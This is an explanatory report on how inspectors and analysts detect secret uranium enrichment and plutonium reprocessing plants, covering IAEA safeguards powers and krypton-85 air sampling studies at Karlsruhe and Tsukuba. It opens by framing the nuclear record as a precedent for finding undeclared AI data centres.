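# Finding secret uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing plants, and what the record implies for hidden AI data centres

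## What inspectors are looking for and what counts as finding it

A state that wants nuclear weapons needs a few kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and producing that material is the hardest part. Most states have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which every party except five recognised nuclear powers renounces such weapons and opens its nuclear industry to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can check well that nuclear material stays in peaceful use at the sites a government has told them about. A plant that a government builds or runs without the declaration its agreements require is called clandestine, or undeclared, and someone has to find it before inspectors can check it.

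Inspectors, intelligence services and independent analysts have looked for secret enrichment and reprocessing plants for decades, with mixed results. Their record now interests people outside the nuclear field, because any agreement requiring states to declare their large artificial intelligence (AI) data centres would face the same difficulty of finding undeclared ones.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

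Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, an explosion is impossible below 20%, and an effective weapon needs much more. The IAEA therefore classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched, while weapons-grade usually means about 90%.

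The standard enrichment machine is the gas centrifuge. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated, and the machine spins the gas very fast. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas very little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas up and its poorer gas down. The enriched product leaves at one end and the depleted remainder, known as tails, at the other.

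Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The spent fuel contains this plutonium along with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive fission products, the fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium chemically, so making plutonium for a weapon requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1995 that every country known to have produced a plutonium explosive had built a reactor mainly for that purpose, even though ordinary power reactors also make plutonium.

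A bomb programme needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Unless it buys or steals the finished material, it needs an enrichment plant to make the uranium or a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, so the search for secret programmes concentrates on these two types of plant.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a state with declared reactors or enrichment plants would more likely favour a small dedicated reactor with a reprocessing plant, or a dedicated enrichment plant, over diverting material from its declared facilities. It judged the risk of detection from diverting material to be high, and a government that expelled the inspectors would lose its nuclear imports and probably face sanctions.

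### How much material, and how much work

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in conversion and manufacture.

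Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can contain less material than these numbers, though people often read them as the minimum. An inspection system that reliably caught the loss of 8 kg of plutonium could therefore still miss enough for one weapon. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg. If the IAEA halved its 8 kg figure to match, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as chronically short, so the choice of number has become a political matter among member states.

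Time matters as much as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state which has already built and tested every other part of the bomb would need seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three weeks if it starts from pure compounds, and one to three months if the plutonium is still inside spent fuel. For low enriched uranium the estimate is three to twelve months. Finding a plant after it has delivered its product may therefore leave only weeks to react.

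For enrichment there is also a measure of effort, the separative work unit (SWU). Shoman, Honnold and colleagues, in *Developing Signatures-Based Safeguards for Enrichment Facilities*, give the standard formula. A plant takes in a mass *F* of feed and splits it into a mass *P* of product and a mass *T* of tails, and the work *W* depends on those masses and on the fraction *x* of uranium-235 in each:

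$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\,\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$$

With masses in kilograms, *W* comes out in SWU. Take one significant quantity at 90% enrichment. The 25 kg of uranium-235 then sits in 27.8 kg of uranium, which is *P*. Natural uranium, at 0.711%, is the feed. Suppose the operator stops stripping the tails when they are down to 0.35%. Since the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out,

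$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T} = 27.8 \times \frac{0.8965}{0.00361} \approx 6{,}900 \text{ kg}$$

and *T* is what remains, about 6,870 kg. The values of *V* are 1.76 for the product, 5.61 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Carrying the full decimals (two large numbers nearly cancel, so early rounding spoils the answer), the three terms are 49 + 38,557 − 33,587, or about 5,000 SWU.

The result depends on how much uranium-235 is assumed to be left in the tails. Leaving 0.3% takes about 5,400 SWU but only 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium, while leaving 0.4% takes about 4,700 SWU and 8 tonnes. So 5,000 SWU is a round figure, give or take a few hundred, and a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could make roughly one significant quantity a year. By the same formula, about three-quarters of the work goes into enriching natural uranium to 5%, the level of reactor fuel. This is one reason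 inspectors keep close account of low enriched uranium, even though it could not itself explode.

### What the IAEA may do

The basic instrument is the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into weapons. The state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors audit the records, count and measure the material, and install seals and cameras. For routine inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice where plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% is present and at least a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. On these visits, inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" within the facilities. In 1995 the Office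 of Technology Assessment reported that inspectors typically still had no access even to buildings next door to those they regularly inspected.

The discovery after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, partly beside inspected facilities, forced the IAEA to strengthen its inspections. The agency found that it could adopt some stronger measures under its existing agreements, including satellite imagery and environmental sampling (collecting dust, soil, water or air to look for traces of nuclear work). Other measures needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that supervise the agency, approved a model Additional Protocol.

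A state with an Additional Protocol in force has to declare far more, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* also lists fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors also gain a right to visit, called complementary access, to make sure that a declared site has no undeclared material or activity, to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declarations, or to confirm that an old facility is out of use. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a place on a site where they are already working. They can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant records. They may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial or proliferation-sensitive information.

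The most important provision for finding hidden plants covers places the state has never declared. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes it as giving the IAEA access, at 24 hours' notice, to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency". Inspectors may use this access only to collect environmental samples at that location and in its immediate vicinity. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means or at neighbouring places.

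Some of the IAEA's powers exist mainly or only on paper:

- Wide-area environmental sampling, which means collecting samples across a region to find a plant whose place is unknown, is in the Additional Protocol. The IAEA may not ask for access to do it, however, until the Board has approved both its use and the procedures and the agency has consulted the state. The glossary of 2022 still presents that approval as a condition to meet and mentions no decision that met it.
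- Special inspections, under the older comprehensive agreements, can reach places beyond the declared ones when the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate. They require consultation, and the extra access comes "in agreement with the State". The Office of Technology Assessment called a request for one "an extraordinary act". It is a real power, but one that depends heavily on the cooperation of the government under suspicion.
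- Everything in the Additional Protocol is a dead letter in a state that has not brought one into force. Concluding a protocol is voluntary, though it binds the state afterwards. The IAEA counted 141 states with one in force on 31 March 2023.

Comprehensive safeguards agreements do not cover every state. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specific items, and that the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept them under voluntary offers.

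Apart from wide-area sampling, all these rights apply only to specific locations. The IAEA must be able to name a location before it can send inspectors there, so it cannot take samples at a building it does not know about.

### Signatures, background and false alarms

Something must therefore draw attention to the place. A signature is a physical trace of an activity that someone can measure from outside the site or after the activity has ended, such as a gas in the air, waste heat, a load on the power grid or specks of uranium in dust. The Office of Technology Assessment was confident that such traces exist, because no industrial process can keep every particle in and even the best filters only reduce releases. A trace may still be hard to pick out from the background, which is the level usually already present from declared plants, past releases or nature.

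Two probabilities describe how well a detection method works. The detection probability is the chance that it raises an alarm when the activity is present, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when the activity is absent. When accounting for declared material, the IAEA generally sets a low false alarm rate, such as 1%, and plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on need.

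Suppose an instrument near a suspected site normally reads 100 units, with random scatter (a standard deviation) of 10, and analysts set the alarm at 123. Background alone will exceed that about 1% of the time. A hidden plant that adds 36 units trips the alarm nine times in ten, but a smaller or better-filtered plant that adds only 10 units trips it one time in ten. Lowering the alarm to 113 raises the chance of detecting the small plant to nearly 40%, but also raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 10%. Only a stronger signal, a steadier background or more measurements can improve detection and reduce false alarms at the same time.

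Suppose the analysts apply the original alarm once to each of 1,000 buildings, one of which holds the larger plant. They should expect about ten false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the real plant. A building that sets off the alarm has only about one chance in twelve of being the plant. The alarm is therefore excellent for cutting 1,000 candidates to about eleven, but far too weak to justify accusing a government.

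### Cues and confirmations

This report distinguishes cues from confirmations. A cue is information that helps searchers decide where to look. A confirmation is evidence, usually gathered on site, of what a suspected place is or was used for. Cues can be valuable even if most of them are wrong, as long as they take few resources to obtain and someone can follow them up. A confirmation must almost always be right, but it only has to apply to a single site.

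| Method | As a cue | As a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85, a gas that reprocessing releases, in distant air | Yes, if the wind carries enough of it to a sampler | Weak: points to reprocessing somewhere upwind, seldom to a building |
| Satellite images, visible and thermal | Yes | Rarely: they show buildings, digging and cooling, and little of what happens inside |
| Electricity demand | Weak: many industries draw similar loads | No |
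| Purchases, informants, intercepted messages | Yes | Not alone: others usually cannot check the source |
| Uranium traces outside the fence | Only at short range | Sometimes, if the isotopes are unmistakable |
| Swipe samples, cloths wiped over surfaces to collect dust | At declared sites, where they can point to work elsewhere | Yes, at a suspected site |
| Inspectors' own observation and measurements | Occasionally, at declared sites | Yes, while the equipment or material is still there |

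Few methods do both jobs well, largely because of distance. By the time a trace has travelled far enough to guide a search, it has mixed with everything else in the air and lost most of the information about where it began. Dust particles on a wall retain that information, including the proportions of the isotopes, but an inspector has to be at the wall to collect them. Cost is another obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment expected air monitoring over wide areas to be "very expensive" and thought monitoring waterways was more practical, though it wanted further study.

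Swipe samples come closest to counting as a finding. The Office of Technology Assessment considers highly enriched uranium a clear warning signal at a plant that should hold only low enriched uranium. But isotopically altered uranium proves only that enrichment took place, not necessarily near where an inspector found the particle, because dust also moves on equipment and clothing. IAEA sampling teams therefore work in pairs, with one person touching the cloth and the other handling everything else. They also swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter, so that they do not mistake a particle from the previous site for evidence against the next one.

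## Krypton-85 released by a reprocessing plant

Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive form of krypton gas that travels much farther than dust. In a favourable wind, a sampler tens of kilometres away can measure it.

### From the fuel rod to the stack

Krypton makes up about one part per million of the air, and almost none of it is radioactive. Krypton-85 is a minor fission product that builds up inside sealed reactor fuel rods. Less than 1% escapes while the rods are intact, according to Roß's doctoral thesis at the University of Hamburg, *Simulation of atmospheric krypton-85 transport* (2010).

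Workers cannot extract the plutonium without opening the fuel rods and releasing the krypton inside. Chopping the rods into pieces frees 2 to 6% of the krypton, and dissolving the pieces in nitric acid frees the rest. A newer process dissolves the fuel in molten salt instead, but *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) notes that the choice of process makes little difference to the releases.

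From there the krypton goes up the stack with the ventilation air. Filters trap nearly all the other fission products, which are mostly solids or react chemically, but krypton is a noble gas and reacts with almost nothing. Schoeppner reproduces IAEA estimates of what a plant releases during routine reprocessing of fuel that contains 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium and has cooled for a year. A becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels.

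| Substance | In the fuel | Share that escapes | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 110 TBq | 100% | 110 TBq |
| Tritium | 4.3 TBq | 30% | 1.3 TBq |
| Iodine-129 | 13 million Bq | 8% | 1 million Bq |
| Caesium-137 | 1,000 TBq | 0.0000003% | 3 million Bq |
| Plutonium-239 | 17 TBq | 0.000009% | 1.6 million Bq |

Measured by activity, the fuel contains about nine times as much caesium-137 as krypton-85, but the plant releases about 37 million times less caesium-137 than krypton-85.

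The half-life of krypton-85, about 10.7 years, also suits the purpose. Radioactive xenon, another noble gas from fission, has half-lives of days at most and decays away before anyone opens the rods. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, and rain washes it out of the air. Krypton-85 loses only about 6% of its activity in a year of storage and almost none during a few weeks in the air, and rain does not remove it. It still decays fast enough that a small mass is easy to detect. The 110 TBq in the table weigh 7.5 grams.

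Krypton-85's long life is also the method's main weakness, because gas that plants released decades ago is still in the air. It forms a worldwide background, which *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015) puts at about 1.5 Bq per cubic metre in the Northern Hemisphere in 2006.

Almost all the krypton-85 entering the atmosphere comes from reprocessing. Cosmic rays make about 0.15 TBq a day worldwide. Roß estimates that all the world's power reactors together release about 170 TBq a year in normal operation, while the French reprocessing plant at La Hague can release more than 1,000 TBq in a day. Reactor accidents are the exception. The 1957 fire at the British Windscale reactor released an estimated 45 TBq, about as much as separating 3 kg of weapons-grade plutonium does, and Chernobyl released several hundred times more.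 Accidents on that scale seldom stay secret, so a strong fresh peak of krypton-85 nearly always means that a plant somewhere upwind is dissolving fuel. It is harder to tell which plant it is and whether its government has declared it.

An operator can in principle capture the krypton. *Controlled Release of Radioactive Krypton Gas* (Watanabe, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan recovered more than 90% of the krypton from the gas they treated in trials between 1988 and 2001. Schoeppner believes that no existing plant does this routinely, because it is expensive and no regulation requires it. He expects that retention equipment at a hidden plant would be a prototype, prone to accidental releases and likely to slow the work. These obstacles don't rule out retention, and a plant that held back 90% of its krypton would emit only as much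 as a plant a tenth its size. Detecting krypton is therefore good evidence of reprocessing, but failing to detect it is much weaker evidence that there is none.

### How much krypton comes with a kilogram of plutonium

The ratio of krypton to plutonium depends mainly on burn-up, the heat produced by each kilogram of fuel. Fission produces krypton-85, so the gas builds up nearly in step with burn-up. Plutonium builds up more slowly because the reactor also consumes it. Some of the new plutonium-239 fissions, and some captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more krypton it holds for each kilogram of plutonium.

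Weapon makers want as little plutonium-240 as possible, so they remove the fuel early, and their plutonium comes with the least krypton. The ratio of krypton to plutonium also depends on the type of fuel. Enriched fuel undergoes more fissions per atom of plutonium produced than natural uranium does, and depleted uranium targets undergo the fewest. After the fuel leaves the reactor, the krypton decays while the plutonium hardly changes, so old fuel has a weaker signature than fresh fuel.

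Schoeppner gives at least 32 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium for ordinary power-reactor fuel at low burn-up when it leaves the reactor, and about 17 TBq for fuel from a heavy-water reactor run to make weapons plutonium. The German pilot plant in Karlsruhe averaged 28 TBq per kilogram, and weapons-grade material would have given about half that. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker use at least 16 TBq per kilogram as their general estimate.

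That figure is a sensible working value but not a true minimum. Half the Karlsruhe average and the ratio in the IAEA estimates above are both 14 TBq per kilogram. Roß cites calculations ranging from 10 to 50 TBq per kilogram, depending on the fuel's enrichment and burn-up. At the bottom of that range, a plant would release nearly 40% less than the 16 TBq estimate implies, but this uncertainty is small compared with the effect of the weather.

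### From the stack to the sampler

Suppose that a hidden plant separates one significant quantity, 8 kg of plutonium, in a week and releases its krypton steadily. At 16 TBq per kilogram of plutonium, it releases 128 TBq over 604,800 seconds, so the release rate *Q* is about 2.1 × 10⁸ Bq per second.

The wind carries the gas away in a plume that grows wider and deeper as it goes. If the wind blows at speed *u* and the plume has spread to a width *w* and a depth *h*, then each second the krypton from one second's release occupies a volume of *u* × *w* × *h*. The concentration *C* that the plant adds to the air is therefore

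$$C = Q \times \frac{1}{u\,w\,h}$$

and the fraction on the right is the dilution factor. The table below assumes a wind of 5 metres per second and a plume that is one-fifth as wide as the distance it has travelled. It lets the plume deepen until it fills the lowest layer of the atmosphere, in which air mixes within a day or two and which is a few hundred metres to 2 km thick. These are round numbers for illustration. The last column compares the result with a detection limit of 0.14 Bq per cubic metre above the background, which comes from measurements in Japan.

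| Distance | Plume width and depth | Dilution factor (s/m³) | Krypton-85 added (Bq/m³) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 200 m × 100 m | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,100 | 15,000 |
| 10 km | 2 km × 300 m | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 70 | 500 |
| 100 km | 20 km × 1 km | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 | 15 |
| 1,000 km | 200 km × 1 km | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 | 1.5 |

On these numbers, a plant of this size is clearly detectable at 100 km and only just detectable at 1,000 km, provided the sampler is inside the plume the whole time. At 100 km, a plume 20 km wide covers about one-thirtieth of the circle around the plant, and a sampler anywhere else on that circle collects ordinary air. If the wind carries the plume over the sampler for only five hours in a week, a week-long sample contains an average of 0.06 Bq per cubic metre from the plant, less than half the limit. Plants also dissolve fuel in batches, so they release krypton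 in bursts, which may or may not coincide with wind blowing towards the sampler. Only measurements can show how often a sampler catches the krypton, and they have been made for two plants.

### What the samplers at Karlsruhe caught

Between 1985 and 1988, German researchers collected weekly air samples at five distances from the Karlsruhe plant, which was then separating plutonium openly. They calculated how often they would have detected the plant separating 4 kg of plutonium in a week, and the smallest weekly amount of weapons-grade plutonium they could have detected.

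| Distance from the plant | Chance of detecting 4 kg a week | Smallest detectable amount, weapons-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

Separating weapons-grade plutonium releases half as much krypton-85 per kilogram as separating the plutonium at Karlsruhe did, so the percentages also apply to 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium separated during the week covered by a single sample.

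At 39 km, the samplers could have detected 200 g in weeks when the wind blew from the plant to the sampler. They would still have missed 8 kg in six weeks out of ten, because a larger release made little difference when the wind blew elsewhere. The "smallest detectable amount" column therefore shows how sensitive the method can be, while the percentages show how reliable it is.

Sampling for more weeks improves the odds of detection, provided the plant keeps running. If the chance of an alarm is 40% each week and each week's wind is independent of the last, four weeks of sampling would give an 87% chance of at least one alarm, but by then the plant would have separated four significant quantities of plutonium. At 130 km it would take about ten weeks to reach 80%, and the plant would have separated ten significant quantities. A sampler at such distances is better suited to detecting a programme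 that runs for months than to giving warning before the first bomb's worth of plutonium is ready.

Accounts of the false alarm rate at Karlsruhe disagree. The researchers put it at under 3.5% for distances up to 40 km. Roß, describing the same study, gives 2.1% at 5 km but 9.9% at 40 km, with detection probabilities (72% and 42%) that closely match the table. A weekly sampler would produce about two false alarms a year at 3.5% and about five at 9.9%. Two a year would be tolerable if inspectors could follow them up, but five would be a poor basis for asking any government for access.

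Roß says that the alarm was set at two standard deviations above the background. If background readings followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary samples would exceed that level, which fits the lower of his two figures. The higher figure would fit a background with more high readings than a normal distribution predicts. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker give a reason to expect such a background. Dilution multiplies concentrations by varying factors instead of adding to them, which produces a distribution with a long upper tail. In Germany, part of that tail came from the plumes of La Hague and of Sellafield in Britain, which raised krypton levels hundreds of kilometres away.

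### What the air at Tsukuba showed

Weekly air samples at Tsukuba, Japan, about 60 km from the Tokai reprocessing plant, showed krypton-85 peaks in the spring and autumn of 1995 to 1997. *Kr-85 and Xe-133 monitoring at MRI, Tsukuba and its importance* compares the samples with the plant's daily release figures and weather data, and attributes the peaks to the plant's operation combined with the seasonal change in the prevailing wind. When Tokai had no influence, the air held about 1.3 Bq per cubic metre, which is normal for that latitude. The sampling therefore detected a working plant from 60 km away, but the analysts already knew where it was and when it ran.

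Kemp and Schlosser (2008), in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, used the Tsukuba measurements to estimate how well the method would detect an undeclared plant. They recommend an alarm level of at least 0.14 Bq per cubic metre above the background, which is 3.4 standard deviations. The theoretical false-positive rate is 0.05%, or one false alarm in about 38 years of weekly sampling. False alarms would be more frequent in practice if the background at Tsukuba also has a long upper tail.

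At that alarm level, a plant that continuously separated 100 g of weapons-grade plutonium a day had a 10% chance of being detected. The chance rose to 50% at 300 g a day and 80% at 900 g a day. The lowest production rate that the samplers could have detected was 45 g a day, with a probability of about 0.6%. Kemp and Schlosser found that the weather affected the detection rate more than anything else.

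Their results also allow a check on the plume calculation. At 16 TBq per kilogram, 45 g a day is a release of about 8 million Bq per second. To raise the air at Tsukuba by 0.14 Bq per cubic metre, it needs a dilution factor of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is just what the simple formula gives for a plume 60 km from its source that is 12 km wide and 1 km deep. So the formula describes the best weeks, well under one in a hundred. For 300 g a day, the amount with an even chance of detection, the factor is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, about seven times lower. In a typical week at Tsukuba, then, the wandering of the wind cost a factor of seven compared with a direct hit. (The result would shift somewhat if Kemp and Schlosser assumed a different release per kilogram.)

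Applying that factor elsewhere would be wrong. One significant quantity a week is about 1,140 g of plutonium a day, so the Tsukuba results imply a detection probability above 80% at 60 km. At Karlsruhe, the probability was only 40% for the same release at 39 km. The winds in Japan may have been more favourable, but the two studies also set different alarm levels, and Kemp and Schlosser assumed continuous reprocessing, whereas the Karlsruhe plant ran on its actual schedule.

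Monitoring of the Karlsruhe and Tokai plants had nearly the same sensitivity in the best weeks, but the two sites differed in how often such weeks came. Schoeppner's comparison suggests a much larger gap in sensitivity. He lists a minimum detectable rate of 200 g a week at 40 km for Karlsruhe and 6,300 g a week at 60 km for Tokai, and attributes the difference to local wind patterns as well as distance. But the Karlsruhe figure is the smallest release that could ever have set off an alarm, while the Tokai figure equals 900 g a day, the amount that Kemp and Schlosser would detect 80% of the time. The smallest release that could have set off an alarm at Tsukuba, the sampling site for Tokai, is 45 g a day, or 315 g a week.

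### Collecting and counting the gas

Krypton is hard to capture, for analysts as well as for the plant's filters. In the German monitoring programme, technicians drew in about 10 cubic metres of air over a week. They removed the water vapour and carbon dioxide, then passed the dried air over activated charcoal cooled with liquid nitrogen to about −196 °C, cold enough for krypton to stick to it. They kept the pressure low so that the oxygen and nitrogen would not condense as well. Warming the charcoal released the krypton, and chromatography, which separates gases by how fast they move through a packed column, removed the remaining gases. The krypton from 10 cubic metres of air would fill about two teaspoons.

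A counter then registers the electrons (beta particles) that krypton-85 in the sample emits as it decays. The analysts also measure the total krypton in the sample to calculate the volume of air it came from. Schoeppner gives the errors as about 1% from the randomness of the decays and 3% from the equipment, and says the method can detect concentrations of 0.001 to 0.01 Bq per cubic metre. That is far below the alarm level of 0.14 Bq, so a better counter would help only a little. A 3% error on a background of 1.5 Bq is already 0.045 Bq, and the background varies.

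The samples need to be large because few of the atoms decay during a measurement. Liquid-xenon detectors that search for rare particles contain traces of krypton, because the xenon is extracted from air. *First Measurement of Solar Neutrinos through Elastic Neutrino-Electron Scattering* (2026) puts the share of krypton-85 in that krypton at 2.69 × 10⁻¹¹, or one atom in 37 billion. At that share, a litre of ordinary air contains about 820,000 atoms of krypton-85, of which about six decay in an hour. This is equivalent to 1.7 Bq per cubic metre, close to the measured background. Measuring the activity to within 3% takes about 1,100 decays. A perfect counter would record that many in about a minute from 10 cubic metres of air, but would need more than a week for a single litre.

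Atom trap trace analysis avoids the wait by counting the atoms themselves. *A Primer on Atom Trap Trace Analysis (ATTA)*, from the University of Science and Technology of China, explains how lasers and a magnetic field slow atoms and hold them in a trap, where they glow. The laser frequency matches one isotope exactly, so the trap captures krypton-85 but not the billions of other krypton atoms. Each trapped atom absorbs and emits light repeatedly, which makes the identification very secure. To reach 3% precision, the trap has to catch only about one in 700 of the krypton-85 atoms in a litre of air.

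The savings in air and time are large:

- With Feng, Hu and colleagues, 1 litre of air and 1.5 hours are enough for a precision of 3%. They also built a sampler that collects air continuously over days or weeks.
- Chu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Online monitoring of atmospheric krypton-85 with hourly time resolution*, joined an automatic purifier to an atom trap. Their system draws in outside air, uses 3 litres for each measurement and delivers a result every 1.5 hours.

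The older counters do at least as well as 3%, so the gain comes from the timing. In the earlier example, a plume crosses a sampler 100 km away for five hours in a week. The weekly sample does not reveal it, but a measurement made while the plume is overhead shows the full 2.1 Bq per cubic metre, fifteen times the alarm level. Comparing the hour of arrival with wind records also narrows down where the gas came from. Small samples also help because an inspector can carry a one-litre bottle more easily than the equipment for processing 10 cubic metres.

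Frequent measurements bring more false alarms, though. Sixteen samples a day is 5,840 a year, so a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce about three false alarms a year. Weekly sampling at the same rate would produce about one every 38 years. Analysts could require two or three high readings in a row, since random instrument error would seldom produce them. A passing plume would, but it could come from a declared plant.

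The traps' lasers can hold a krypton atom only once it is in an excited state, which is usually produced by an electric discharge. The discharge also drives krypton into the chamber walls, and this krypton leaks into later samples. To remove it, operators following the older routine washed the system with argon for 16 hours. *Rapid processing of 85Kr/Kr ratios using Atom Trap Trace Analysis* (2017) describes a faster procedure that counts each sample for one hour and washes for 2.25 hours.

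Exciting the atoms with light instead of a discharge would remove the cause. According to USTC's *Researchers Realize All-optical Atom Trap Trace Analysis*, the discharge also wastes sample and excites few atoms. In 2025 the all-optical method was used to date old ice with less material than before, as Optics & Photonics News' *all optical method for dating ice cores* describes. That work measured krypton-81, a natural isotope with a far longer half-life than krypton-85. Nobody has yet shown the same gain for krypton-85 in air samples, but the physics is similar enough to make it likely.

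Guida, Lin and Simgen (2025), in *Improved and automated krypton assay for low-background xenon detectors with Auto-RGMS*, are automating a measurement of krypton in xenon that should reach a few parts per quadrillion. Their instrument measures all the krypton in a very pure gas and infers the krypton-85 from the total. Fresh air always contains about the same amount of ordinary krypton, so measuring the total would not help monitor a reprocessing plant. Their improved chromatography might still be useful for purifying air samples.

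The most directly useful recent work analyses old weekly air samples. Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection has collected these since 1973, at up to 26 places in Germany and abroad. Brander (2025) described how the office is analysing the samples from 2005 to 2024, using wind models to trace where the air had been before it was sampled.

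## Searching a whole region for krypton-85

The samplers at Karlsruhe and Tsukuba stood near plants at known locations. Someone looking for a plant at an unknown location cannot choose the downwind side and will rarely be close to the plant except by luck. The question becomes how many samples a search must spread over a territory before one lands in a plume, rather than how often the wind blows towards a single sampler.

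### Stations beside a known plant

Krypton-85 from a secret plant is easier to detect when the plant's location is known, as it is for Israel's underground reprocessing plant near Dimona. Israel does not acknowledge the plant, and no international inspectors check it. In *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, Schoeppner assumed that it separated 18 kg of plutonium a year, which would release about 0.8 TBq of krypton-85 a day. He used recorded weather to simulate the plume for each day of 2010 and noted where it would stand out from the background by at least two standard deviations.

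The wind at Dimona blows mostly towards the south-southeast and the west-southwest, so two or three stations in those directions would monitor the plant almost constantly. They would work best a few kilometres from the plant, inside Israel. A station in south-western Jordan would detect the plant on about 10% of days, according to Schoeppner's report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts.

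A ten per cent detection rate can help check that a plant stays shut. With daily samples, ordinary air would set off a two-standard-deviation alarm about 2.3% of the time, or eight days a year. A working plant would add more than thirty alarms a year. An analyst could not trust any single alarm, but could tell within a year whether the plant was running, provided the background varies as expected and the plant has no equipment to retain its krypton.

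Schoeppner proposes the same two or three stations for Yongbyon, North Korea's reprocessing site, but the hills and winds there keep the plumes close to the plant. If the plant separated 8 kg of plutonium every two months, a station in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, would detect krypton-85 on about 15% of the days when the plant released any. Stations outside the country would probably detect nothing unless the plant separated 8 kg a week. Monitoring Yongbyon therefore requires North Korea's consent or a site in its capital. In the 1990s, Russian intelligence officers took detection equipment supplied by the CIA into Russia's embassy in Pyongyang. Schoeppner reports that this equipment is commonly assumed to have measured krypton-85.

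### Why the variation matters more than the level

In the early Cold War the air held very little krypton-85, and British aircraft collected samples high over the Soviet Union to look for it. In the 1980s American scientists estimated the entire Soviet plutonium stock from the krypton-85 in the atmosphere, after subtracting what American plants had released. This method cannot reveal a small plant now, because the atmosphere holds too much krypton-85. Roß estimates that it held about 5.4 million TBq in 2005, and the 128 TBq released in separating 8 kg of plutonium is one part in 42,000 of that.

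Nuclear tests in the atmosphere produced about 160,000 TBq of krypton-85 up to 1980, but what remained by 2007 made up only about 0.2% of the total stock.

In 2010 the baseline, meaning the level between peaks, was 1.36 Bq per cubic metre in the Northern Hemisphere and 1.30 in the Southern, a little below the 1.5 given in the 2015 literature. Brander, Ross and colleagues found in *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited* that the baseline in the German and Swiss samples dipped slightly until 2011, rose until 2017 and has fallen slightly since. They give no new average, but the changes are small enough that the northern baseline is probably still near 1.4.

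A perfectly even background would do little harm, because analysts could subtract it. Only the measurement error would remain, about 3% of the reading. Plumes from declared plants are harder to remove, since an analyst would have to know when each plant released its krypton and where the wind took it. Schoeppner's alarm threshold *T* combines the two:

$$T = 2\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

Here *σ<sub>m</sub>* is the measurement error and *σ<sub>b</sub>* is the standard deviation caused by passing plumes. At a baseline of 1.4 Bq per cubic metre, the measurement error is 0.042, so the threshold *T* is about 0.08 where no plumes arrive. Schoeppner counts a *σ<sub>b</sub>* of 0.05 to 0.5 as medium. Across that range the threshold rises from 0.13 to 1.0, which is twelve times its value without plumes. Halving the baseline could at most halve the threshold.

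The baseline level of krypton-85 differs by less than 5% between the northern and southern hemispheres, because air mixes between them in about ten months. But the level varies far less in the south, because all the large reprocessing plants are in the north. This makes plumes easier to detect in the south, and in Roß's simulations some stayed detectable for several thousand kilometres.

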